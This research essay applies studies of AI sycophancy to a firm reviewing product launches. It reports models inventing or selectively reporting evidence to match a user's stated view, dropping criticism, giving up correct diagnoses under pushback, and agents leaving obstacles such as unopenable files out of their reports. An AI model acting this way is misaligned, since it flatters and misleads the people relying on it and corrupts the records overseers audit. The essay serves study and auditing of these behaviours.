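The simulated user starts undecided between two claims, one true and one false. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the true claim. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot gives whatever reply best supports the opinion the user stated in that round, even if it has to invent the evidence.

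The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened in half the conversations.

False certainty was less common when the chatbot was stopped from inventing evidence, but it still rose with sycophancy. To see why, suppose the firm's launch is failing but the manager believes it is healthy. Each week the advisor sees two figures, such as repeat orders and returns, and each has a 60 percent chance of looking bad. A truthful but agreeable advisor can report a good figure whenever at least one of the two looks good, which happens in 64 percent of weeks. The manager would hear good news slightly less often, in 60 percent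 of weeks, if the launch really were healthy and the advisor impartial.

Warning users also helped only partly. Warned users knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how sycophantic it was from its replies. When it was sycophantic most of the time, they detected this and stopped relying on it. But at sycophancy rates between 10 and 50 percent, they still reached false certainty significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, because they kept treating its replies as partly informative. Combining the warning with a truthful chatbot didn't remove the problem. Warned users were more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that selectively reported true evidence than to one that invented evidence, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

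The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' work has no source of evidence besides the advisor, but a launch manager can check the sales figures. Their results therefore best describe the danger for managers who now read only the advisor's summary.

There is also evidence that models can resist a manager who wants to persist with a failing investment. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini played a consultant to a finance vice president who had invested in one division, watched it decline for five years, and now proposed to put more research money into it. The model supported none of 500 such proposals. But it wasn't very discerning, since it also supported only 12.6 percent of proposals to move the money to the other division.

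The result reversed when two AI agents made the investment decision together as equals. They kept backing the failing course in 99.2 percent of trials, compared with 46.2 percent when one agent decided and the other only advised. A firm that has several AI agents review a struggling launch shouldn't treat their consensus as independent opinions.

At this step an auditor might see review dates slipping, or fewer launches stopped early than in previous years. The most direct sign is a weekly summary with a larger share of good news than the figures it summarizes.

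### Judging the result

When the sales period ends, the manager must decide whether the launch succeeded. An advisor may be more lenient toward that manager than toward someone else with the same result. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested such leniency in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, using 200 online posts in which people described their own behavior in personal conflicts. Seven models first commented on each post when it was presented as an unnamed narrator's account, then received the same post as a message from the user.

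The models often dropped their criticism when they addressed the user directly. The share of critical judgments they withheld ranged from 27.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3 percent for Llama 3.3. Shifts in the opposite direction were much rarer. The wording may explain some of the difference, because the researchers asked the models to comment on the narrator's actions but sent the user's version without a question.

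Li and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more sycophantic, by 17 to 25 percentage points, when they added information about how the user had been feeling. The posts concern personal conduct, so the figures don't apply to sales results. Still, a manager who opens a review by describing a miserable quarter may get a gentler verdict than the launch deserves.

Managers already redefine a launch's purpose after a clear miss, and an advisor might write a persuasive case for the new purpose. One sign of this is a measure of success that appears in the review but not in the original plan. Honest corrections to plans would reclassify some hits as misses, so an auditor should be suspicious if nearly all the changes turn misses into hits.

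### Explaining the result

Even when everyone accepts that a launch missed its target, the manager may propose the wrong cause, and the advisor may drop a better explanation to agree with the manager. Researchers can measure similar behavior in medical diagnosis, where they know the right answer. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), nine models acted as clinicians while a patient pressed a mistaken diagnosis over three turns. The models switched to the patient's diagnosis 23.2 percent of the time overall, and 32.1 percent when it closely resembled the correct one.

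This is a problem for the launch firm, where managers' wrong explanations are usually plausible, such as blaming poor shelf placement when the real problem was price. Some of the newest models do resist absurd suggestions very well. When patients insisted that they had an invented condition, Claude Sonnet 5 never agreed and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed in 2.8 percent of cases, while the older Gemma-3-27B agreed in half.

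A model's accuracy when no one objects is a poor guide to whether it will keep a correct answer when someone does. *CausalT5k* (2026) put 304 questions about cause and effect to several models, then challenged their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially answered 96.7 percent correctly but abandoned three-quarters of those correct answers when challenged. GPT-5.2 initially answered 87.8 percent correctly and abandoned only 12.7 percent of its correct answers. If the firm had chosen between these two by initial accuracy alone, it would have picked the one more likely to give up a correct explanation when a manager objected.

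The wrong explanation may not have to come from the manager. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that models follow any new claim in the prompt, whoever makes it. An agency's report blaming the retailer, pasted into the chat, could then sway the model about as much as the manager's own opinion. An auditor therefore has to check whether the claim came with evidence.

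The sign to look for is that the advisor changes its explanation without new facts. In a saved conversation, for example, it might name price as the likely cause, then agree that shelf placement was to blame after the manager replies that the price was fine.

### Examples that fit the manager's theory

A manager who suspects that a launch failed because of its price may ask the advisor for similar cases. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes what happens if the advisor picks examples to fit the theory the manager has just stated.

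The model starts with a person who has seen some data, d₀, and assigns each possible hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). The person chooses one hypothesis, h\*, to state, and the chance of choosing each hypothesis equals their belief in it. An impartial source replies with examples from the real process. The person then multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the examples would be if that hypothesis were true. With enough examples, the person settles on the hypothesis that best predicts what really happens.

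A sycophantic source instead draws its example, d₁, from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect if the stated hypothesis were true. The person doesn't know this and updates in the usual way:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) ÷ Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The average new belief depends on how often each example appears. People state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, and the source draws examples from whatever hypothesis they state, so d₁ appears with probability Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀). This sum is also the denominator of the new belief, so the two cancel. Adding up over all possible examples leaves p(h | d₀), the belief the person started with, regardless of the truth.

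Suppose 100 managers are undecided about whether price or distribution caused a missed target. Fifty tell the advisor it was price, and 50 tell it distribution. An example points to price 80 percent of the time if price is the cause and 20 percent of the time if distribution is. The advisor gives each manager one example, drawn as if that manager's theory were true. Of the 50 price managers, 40 are now 80 percent sure of price, and the other 10 are 80 percent sure of distribution. The distribution managers split the opposite way. Average belief in price is still 50 percent, but nobody is undecided any more. If the advisor keeps drawing examples as if the theory each manager first named were true, almost all of them will become nearly certain of that theory, and half of them will be wrong. This is superstitious learning, even though the managers reason correctly from the examples they see.

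Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then saw another sequence from the AI model GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the model chose its sequences.

| Sequences the model showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
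|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Model's default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model. Most still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, which was appropriate because their hypotheses were wrong. Users of the default model became slightly more confident, though 94 percent of them were wrong.

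In a fifth group, the researchers told the model to praise participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. This group found the rule 11.8 percent of the time, no worse than with the default model, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the tone.

The evidence is weaker than the fivefold difference suggests. The researchers had predicted that confirming sequences would lead to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, but the difference between 8.4 and 14.1 percent wasn't significant (p = 0.143). The comparison between random sequences and the default model was exploratory, though the difference is far too large to be due to chance. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 percent never gave a final confidence rating, against 1.8 percent in the confirming group. If those who left were doing badly, the random group's results would overstate its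 discovery rate. But even if all of them would have failed, the rate would still be about 25 percent.

The task was also abstract and took about five minutes. The default model may have treated each hypothesis as a request to check it, rather than trying to please the user. Either way, the result would be just as unhelpful to a manager looking for the cause of a miss. The visible sign is a review that cites several past launches that support its explanation and none that contradict it, although the firm's files contain both. The launch firm could copy the most successful group by having managers read about past launches picked at random.

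### Writing down the lesson

Later managers see only the written rule, so they never see what the advisor leaves out of it. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a summary can change a judgment. They had AI models condense 300 sections of quarterly reports, in which large US companies discuss their results, to about 4 percent of their original length. Two other models then judged each company's prospects as good, neutral or bad from either the full text or the summary.

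Reading a standard summary instead of the full text changed the judgment in 31.5 percent of cases, while rereading the full text changed it in 7.0 percent. The summaries kept the main results but dropped many of the facts that qualified them, such as caveats and comparisons. These qualifying facts made up 25 percent of all facts in the full text but 9 percent in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing qualifications back, the original judgment returned in 37 percent of the cases that had changed. Adding the same number of other facts restored it in only 16 to 19 percent.

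None of this is sycophancy, because no user had stated a view and different models shifted the judgments in different directions. An agreeable advisor might drop mainly the qualifications that the manager dislikes, but the study didn't test that.

At the launch firm, a review might find that deep opening discounts worked in two of three launches, and that the main competitor had run out of stock both times. The advisor then drafts the rule "open with a deep discount" without mentioning that it is based on three launches or that the competitor had run out of stock. An auditor can spot such rules because they leave out the number of cases, the conditions and any dissenting view.

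### Checking only the unwelcome answers

Managers could catch many of these distortions by checking the advisor's answers, but it matters which answers they check. Cheng and Reshidi found that checking mainly the surprising answers can make agreement a developer's best policy, even though nobody rewards it. This result depends on how much each check costs the developer.

When users check an answer, they learn the truth, and a less accurate model's answer tends to be further from it, so the developer loses some reputation on average. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, the developer can avoid that loss when the model's answers stay close to the user's own view.

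In one of the paper's numerical examples, users check a quarter of all answers regardless of content. The best policy is then to exaggerate how far each answer departs from the user's view by about 19 percent. If users instead rarely check expected answers, and check surprising ones up to a quarter of the time, the best policy is to shift about 85 percent of answers toward the user's view and exaggerate only the most surprising ones. Even if users checked every answer, an exaggeration of about 6 percent would remain, according to the paper's formula.

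Checking only surprising answers can be sensible for an individual. If managers are blamed only when advice leads the firm to depart from its usual practice, they have more reason to check advice that recommends a departure. Survey evidence on whether people behave this way is mixed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51 percent of participants said they check AI answers selectively, and some said they check only when an answer seems wrong or strange. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only what seems obviously false.

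A firm's habits can distort its own audit of the advisor, though they won't change how a developer trains a model for millions of users. Suppose the advisor gives 80 welcome assessments and 20 unwelcome ones, and a fifth of each group is wrong. A firm that checks only the unwelcome ones will find four errors, all too pessimistic, and miss 16 that are too optimistic. Its error log will make the advisor look too negative, and anyone who rewrites the advisor's instructions to correct the logged errors will make the advisor more agreeable.

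The firm can avoid this by checking a random sample of all the advice, welcome or not. Cheng and Reshidi's result suggests the firm should then watch for overly bold answers as well as agreeable ones.

### How explained-away misses switch off a warning

An agreeable advisor could also stop the firm from noticing that a routine needs replacing. The figures here are made up for illustration.

Suppose the launch firm uses one routine for all 60 launches in a year, and 30 of them miss their targets. Managers blame the routine for 15 of the misses. They attribute the other 15 to outside causes, such as a late shipment, and leave those launches out of the routine's record. The recorded success rate is therefore 30 out of 45, or 67 percent. The firm looks for an alternative whenever a routine's recorded rate falls below 70 percent, so it starts looking.

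Now suppose the advisor helps managers find outside causes for all but six of the misses. The recorded rate rises to 30 out of 36, or 83 percent. The rule no longer applies, so the firm keeps the routine even though it missed half of its targets.

The advisor wouldn't have to be nearly that persuasive. If managers excuse three more misses than before, the rate is 30 out of 42, or 71 percent, and nobody looks for an alternative. Relabeling two of the 15 counted misses as hits would have the same effect, since 32 out of 45 is also 71 percent.

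All the excuses might be true, because shipments do arrive late. The error is looking for outside causes only when a launch misses. If outside causes explain 24 of the 30 misses, luck probably helped many of the hits too. A manager who removed 24 hits for the same reason would be left with six hits and six misses, a success rate of 50 percent. An auditor can check for this imbalance by comparing the shares of misses and hits that the firm's reviews attribute to outside causes. In this illustration, the shares are 80 percent of misses and zero percent of hits.

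## What experiments show about AI agreement, confidence and choices

Experiments in which people consult an agreeable AI model have produced conflicting results. In the largest, talking to the model led people away from their first inclination. In several others, people became more certain they had been right. A manager at the launch firm could react either way, and the differences between the experiments give some idea of which reaction is more likely.

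### How agreeable current models are

In the 2025 version of a paper since published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorse a user's actions. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47 percent more often than human advisers, who endorsed them 39 percent of the time. The models also took the writer's side in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and they endorsed the acts described in 47 percent of 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible behavior.

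For the general requests and the harmful acts, these rates count only replies that clearly took a position. The typical model did so for 885 of the requests and 1,432 of the acts, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose this narrow measure because a reply that simply helps with a plan can also come across as approval. The forum posts have a different limitation, which is that every writer had lost the vote. A model could therefore err only by being too lenient, and one that blamed every writer would have had a perfect score.

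Conlon and Schwardmann compared far more models, on decisions closer to a manager's. They sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described one of 30 economic or social decisions and mentioned which way the user was leaning. Another AI model then counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each reply. All 102 models gave more arguments for it than against it. Sycophancy on this measure hasn't risen since 2024. Its estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also tried three models at both low and high reasoning effort and found them about equally one-sided at each.

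Two details of the scoring could hide differences between the models. In 27 percent of cases the rater found no arguments on either side, and the researchers scored those cases as evenly balanced. They also rated only the first reply, so a model that starts out balanced and gives in as soon as the user objects would score well.

### Obstacles missing from a report

A model can also mislead a manager by omitting facts unrelated to the manager's opinion. In two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the company's newest models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made the omissions substantially less common. Mowshowitz (2026), in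 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the two models, expects such tests to become more misleading over time. According to the safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing an evaluation.

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to average the return rates for a launch from 12 regional files, and three of the files won't open. The agent reports the average of the other nine without mentioning the gap. If the three missing regions had the most returns, the firm will draw the wrong lesson from the launch. But the agent might have done the same whatever the manager hoped to hear, in which case the omission isn't sycophancy. Mirrored prompts wouldn't reveal it, because both reports would have the same gap. An auditor would have to compare the report with the files.

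### An experiment in which choices converged

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested how agreeable advice affects decisions. Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten tasks drawn from a set of 30. The tasks included forecasting a company's earnings, choosing how much to produce when demand is uncertain, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most tasks paid real money. The researchers took all 30 from earlier work by other economists, which kept them from picking tasks that would favor one result.

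After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. In the giving task, for example, they chose between "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions for that task. In the first, participants went straight to their final decision. In the second, they first chatted for up to four minutes with an AI model set up to resemble ordinary ChatGPT. In the third, the model was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Everyone completed three or four tasks in each condition.

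The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If agreeable advice pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap should widen. They expressed the gap in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

| | No chat | Ordinary model | More sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's arguments that favored the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
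| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change in the gap compared with no chat | – | −0.22 | −0.03 |

Although the ordinary model favored the user's leaning, it closed about a fifth of the gap between the two groups. Both moved toward the middle by similar amounts, 0.11 and 0.10 standard deviations. The estimated effect was convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of those it passed a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.10). Choices moved apart by that standard in only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Chance alone would produce about one or two such results in each direction, so it could explain the coffee result but not all ten convergent ones.

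Most of the tasks have no correct answer, so convergence isn't always an improvement. On the seven that do, participants who had talked to the ordinary model made slightly smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best choice, whether or not the task had a correct answer. These results don't show whether the gain in accuracy justified the rise in confidence.

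Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most of them (84.7 percent) correctly expected the model to be sycophantic, but 82.3 percent predicted that it would make choices diverge, and only 10 percent predicted as much convergence as occurred. The survey had just drawn their attention to sycophancy, which probably made their forecasts more pessimistic. Still, an auditor who finds one-sided advice in a firm's chat logs should be slow to assume that the advice made decisions worse.

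The more sycophantic model removed nearly all of the convergence but didn't reverse it. Its effect on the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.34). If convergence falls linearly as the model's arguments become more one-sided, choices would stop converging when about 80 percent of the arguments favored the user. None of the 102 models in the comparison was as one-sided as the more sycophantic model. But the researchers needed only one added instruction to produce it, and a firm that tells its advisor to be supportive of managers might produce something similar by accident.

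The content of the model's messages seems to have mattered more than their manner. Choices converged more when the model mentioned more facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. The balance of its arguments predicted convergence better than its level of flattery did. Choices didn't converge more after longer chats, so the extra time to think probably wasn't responsible. These are correlations across conversations, and participants partly shaped what the model told them.

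### Conviction, certainty and self-image

Cheng and colleagues found less reassuring results when people asked about their own conduct. In their first experiment, 804 people read about a personal conflict in which human readers had blamed the person asking for advice. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed that person's behavior or agreed with the human readers, and answered questions as if they were the person in the story. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who read the other reply. They were also 1.45 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

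In the second, more realistic experiment, another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers had modified the model to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic, and they checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. The sycophantic version raised people's sense of being right by 1.04 points, from about 4.2 to 5.2, and lowered their willingness to make repairs by 0.49 points. Adjusting for personality, demographics and attitudes toward AI barely changed the results. In both experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

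The sycophantic model's responses included less about the other person in the conflict and that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues, who hadn't planned this analysis in advance, suggest this may be why people became less willing to make amends. A manager who blames the sales team for a missed target could get a similarly one-sided account.

Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's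 enjoyment of the conversation. This fits the finding that argument balance predicted choices better than flattery did.

In the same research, ordinary chatbots given no instructions to agree or disagree had no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, describes an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives, the kind of people the launch firm employs. They looked at the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone made a second forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, while the people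 who talked to peers became more cautious. The ChatGPT users' forecasts turned out worse than the peer group's.

An agreeable advisor is only one possible explanation for this result. ChatGPT may have projected the share price's recent rise into the future, whatever the executive thought. Its detailed answers may have made people feel better informed than they were. The peers may also have helped for reasons unrelated to AI, because groups that compare forecasts tend to abandon the extreme ones, and few executives want to seem more excitable than their peers.

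Splitting the forecasts by starting point could help separate these explanations. If agreement was the cause, executives who began more pessimistic than average should have become more pessimistic after consulting ChatGPT. If ChatGPT simply gave optimistic answers about Nvidia, both the optimists and the pessimists should have raised their forecasts. An average increase would fit both explanations when most people start out hopeful.

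The accuracy result is also weaker than one might expect from 300 forecasts. Everyone was forecasting the same company's share price, so which group did better depended largely on how that one price moved. If Nvidia had surged, the optimists would have looked more accurate. The rise in confidence is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where the price went, but it still comes from a single forecasting problem with a famous and fast-rising stock.

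### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the experiments used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one, and had no group that thought the dispute over without AI. So the sycophantic model may have made people surer of themselves, or the non-sycophantic one may have made them less sure.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic model left opposite-leaning people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary model did, but no further apart than people who had no conversation. Without the no-chat group, the result would have looked like evidence that AI advice moves people further apart.

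If the launch firm is deciding whether managers should use AI at all, it should look at experiments that compared using AI with not using it, where the best evidence is mildly favorable. If it is choosing between two advisors or two sets of instructions, it should look at experiments that compared more and less agreeable versions. In all three of those studies, the more agreeable version left people more attached to their starting view.

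The difference between measuring beliefs and measuring choices probably explains less. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they thought and intended, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann mostly observed what people did with money at stake. But Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants how sure they were that the right answer lay on the side they had first leaned toward, and talking to the ordinary model didn't push the two groups apart on that question either. People's confidence in their final choice did rise. A manager may therefore change a decision and leave the conversation more confident, so an auditor can't treat higher confidence alone as a sign of flattery.

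People may also expect AI models to agree with them and discount the advice accordingly. Conlon and Schwardmann favor this explanation for why slanted advice didn't make people's choices diverge. They found that the choices of people who use AI at least weekly converged more than those of people who use it less, but frequent users may differ in other ways. The effect of the more sycophantic model showed no trend over the ten tasks, so participants don't seem to have learned to correct for the extra slant, although each of them used that model only three or four times. In the political experiments, people considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one biased, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were discounting sycophantic advice.

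Discounting can't explain the convergence by itself anyway, because people move toward each other only if the advisor tells them something useful.

The explanation that best fits the pattern of results is that they depended on whether the model had useful information. In the experiment where choices converged, the opening message described the problem, and the model could often help by calculating an answer or pointing out something the person had overlooked. In the live experiment on personal conflicts, the model had only one side's account, and in the Nvidia experiment, nobody knew the next month's stock price.

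This explanation fits less well with the finding that choices converged about as much on subjective tasks as on tasks with a correct answer. An AI model can't determine how generous someone wants to be, but its advice can still remind them that the experimenters will double whatever they give, which may be enough to change their decision.

### When the advisor knows only what the manager told it

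Two managers at the launch firm are forecasting sales of the same product. One expects 12,000 units and the other 8,000, a gap of 4,000. Each consults the advisor separately. The advisor is agreeable, so it adds 1,000 units to its estimate for the optimist and subtracts 1,000 for the pessimist. Each manager then moves halfway toward the figure they were given.

If the advisor has good evidence of its own for 10,000 units, it tells the optimist 11,000 and the pessimist 9,000. If it has only what each manager told it, it adds the slant to their own figures and tells them 13,000 and 7,000. The table shows how far apart the two managers end up.

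| | Managers take the figure at face value | Managers correct for the slant |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor has its own evidence | 3,000 units | 2,000 units |
| Advisor has only the manager's account | 5,000 units | 4,000 units |

The advisor is equally sycophantic in all four cases. The managers converge in the top row even if they don't notice the advisor's slant, because the evidence outweighs it. In the bottom row they can only stay where they were or move further apart.

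Correcting for the slant doesn't fully protect a manager in the bottom row. The optimist who subtracts 1,000 from the advisor's figure gets 12,000 again and may take this as independent confirmation, although the advisor has only repeated the manager's own number.

Many launch decisions are probably closer to the bottom row than the tasks in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The deciding fact is often one that the firm's own people know, such as how reliable a supplier is or why a retailer has gone quiet, and the advisor gets it from the manager. This is an inference, since no experiment here varied how much information the advisor had about a real company. It would also be wrong for some decisions, because an advisor with access to the firm's sales files has its own evidence, and even one without access may have information about how similar products sold elsewhere.

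By the same reasoning, agreement may do more harm after a launch than before it. General knowledge helps a manager plan, but explaining a miss depends more on what happened inside the firm. The manager is also partly judging their own conduct, much like the people who described their personal conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity. Their results might therefore apply fairly well to the launch firm's planning but poorly to its reviews.

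None of these experiments let people learn from real results over time. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants typically made their ten decisions within an hour, and the researchers describe no feedback between them. One of the tasks was a real investment, but it pays out a year later. The executives could check their forecast after a month, but the experiment didn't have them return to ChatGPT to explain the error and forecast again. In the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, participants did get new evidence in every round, but in most conditions the AI model chose it. By contrast, a launch manager gets the sales figures, asks the advisor why the product missed its target, and treats the answer as the firm's knowledge in the next planning conversation.

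## Whether the effect builds up over years

An overly favorable answer becomes a lasting problem in the firm only if something carries it beyond the manager's conversation with the AI. No published study seems to have followed firms or teams with agreeable AI advisors for months or years. The longest relevant experiment lasted three weeks and dealt with personal advice.

One way to tell whether a fault is lasting is to imagine removing the advisor. If the firm's judgment would recover within weeks, the fault was in the conversations with the advisor. Otherwise, it has become part of the firm's habits, procedures or records, which could happen in at least four ways.

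### Asking colleagues less

Colleagues can correct a manager only if the manager talks to them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreeable AI changes how people feel about such conversations. In their longest experiment, they assigned 1,364 people to an AI model that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no AI. Those with a model discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks.

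People who used the affirming model became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral model. Users of the affirming model were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. The time people spent with others didn't change.

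The finding about effort comes from a separate experiment, in which 592 people each had a single conversation with a model. Those who talked to an affirming model expected to need a little more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had discussed the matter enough. The second result may matter more to a firm, because a manager who feels finished with a question has little reason to take it to the finance department.

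These experiments offer only weak evidence that the effect builds up. The shift toward AI advice appeared early and then persisted. People's certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, and the affirming model didn't lead them to rate themselves more favorably against the average person. They did increasingly feel that the AI understood them, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. A workplace advisor that remembers its users might have a stronger effect. But managers often have to talk to a colleague, however tiring the conversation is, because they need that person's approval or information.

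Dunham (2026), in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, reports a theory by Dirk Lindebaum and co-authors of how the habit could do lasting damage. They argue that managers under time pressure ask a chatbot instead of talking to the people involved, and so miss the firsthand experience that teaches them to diagnose problems. The theory also predicts better judgment when managers know they will have to answer for a decision. As far as the published evidence shows, nobody has yet tested either prediction on managers over several years.

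### Counting one model as several opinions

Suppose marketing, finance and operations each ask the same model about a launch, and each reports that the plan is sound. An approval committee that counts these reports as three independent opinions makes the same mistake as a manager who asks the model three times and counts each answer as a separate opinion.

Whether the committee sees disagreement depends on what the departments already thought of the plan. If finance has doubts, an agreeable model will tend to support them, and the disagreement will stay visible. The endorsements all agree when all three departments already like the plan, which is also when the committee most needs an outside opinion.

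The mistake will last if the firm changes its procedures because of it. After two years in which the departments almost always agreed, someone might propose dropping the approval meeting for launches under $1 million. The agreement would look like evidence that the meeting was unnecessary, and the new rule would remain after the firm had replaced the model. Giving each department a model from a different company would help only partly, because different models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

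### When AI-written reports become the record

Next year, an AI model may read a launch review that another model drafted this year. AI summaries tend to drop qualifications, so each round could make the firm's lessons sound more certain. There is no field evidence on this, but *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar loop mathematically.

In their model, each person starts with one equally reliable piece of information about an unknown quantity, then repeatedly moves toward the views of the people they listen to. An AI system averages everyone's beliefs and reports the result back to them. Its answer, a, changes from one round to the next as follows:

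a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

Here m is the average belief in the system's training data, possibly weighted toward some people, and ρ is the share of its old answer that the system keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. Each person gives the AI's answer a weight of β and their colleagues' views the remaining 1 − β. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, and the model shows how much each group's original information counts toward it.

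Suppose the launch firm's sales department has twice as many people as its service department, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own department as to someone in the other. Everyone gives the AI a weight of 30 percent. A fast system keeps 10 percent of its old answer each round, and a slow one keeps 90 percent. The table shows the equations' results for this case.

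| Situation | Weight of the sales department's information in the final belief |
|---|---|
| Ideal, with each person counting equally | 67% |
| No AI | 78% |
| Sales wrote 67% of the files, fast updating | 71% |
| Sales wrote 67% of the files, slow updating | 68% |
| Sales wrote 90% of the files, fast updating | 86% |
| Sales wrote 90% of the files, slow updating | 89% |

The AI helps if the files represent the departments fairly and does harm if sales wrote most of them. Slow updating keeps the result close to the original shares, which helps only if those shares were about right.

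A developer wouldn't know exactly how separate the groups are or how heavily each relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of training weights would improve on having no AI across a range of cases. They find that some choices would if the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none would above a certain speed. An assistant that searches the firm's shared drive may behave like a fast updater, since a report that someone files today can shape its answer tomorrow.

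They also find that separate systems for separate topics always do better than no AI, provided each learns from the people who know its topic and those people rely on it most. Replacing them with a single shared system makes learning worse on at least one topic. But the model leaves out two important features of the launch firm. The model's AI averages beliefs without flattering anyone, and no new evidence arrives after the start, whereas the firm gets sales figures continually.

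In *When Should AI Follow?*, Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) simulate what happens when one decision maker inherits another's history. The simulated AI gives every decision in its memory equal weight, while the simulated human gives recent decisions more weight. In a simplified version, each makes a good decision next if its average of past decisions is above one half. An AI that inherits four good decisions out of ten will keep making bad ones, while one that inherits six will keep making good ones. The simulated human could recover from the poor start if the last few decisions were good, but it could also make bad decisions despite the good start if the last few were bad.

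In the full simulations, the pair did best when the AI type followed a human type that had performed well. When the human type had performed badly, an agent that ignored history and chose at random did better than the AI type. Sen and Jakkaraju don't claim that real AI systems average their history this way, but their result suggests that the quality of the firm's record matters more when an advisor uses it more consistently.

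Bad entries can also survive because they are popular. Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, simulated 100 firms that adopt practices from a shared catalogue of what leading firms have in common. Halfway through, the researchers changed the environment so that earlier knowledge no longer predicted what would work. Fewer than one in twelve practices then lost support. A rule that appears in forty of the launch firm's reviews may likewise be popular because of conditions that ended years ago.

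### When the advisor also judges the results

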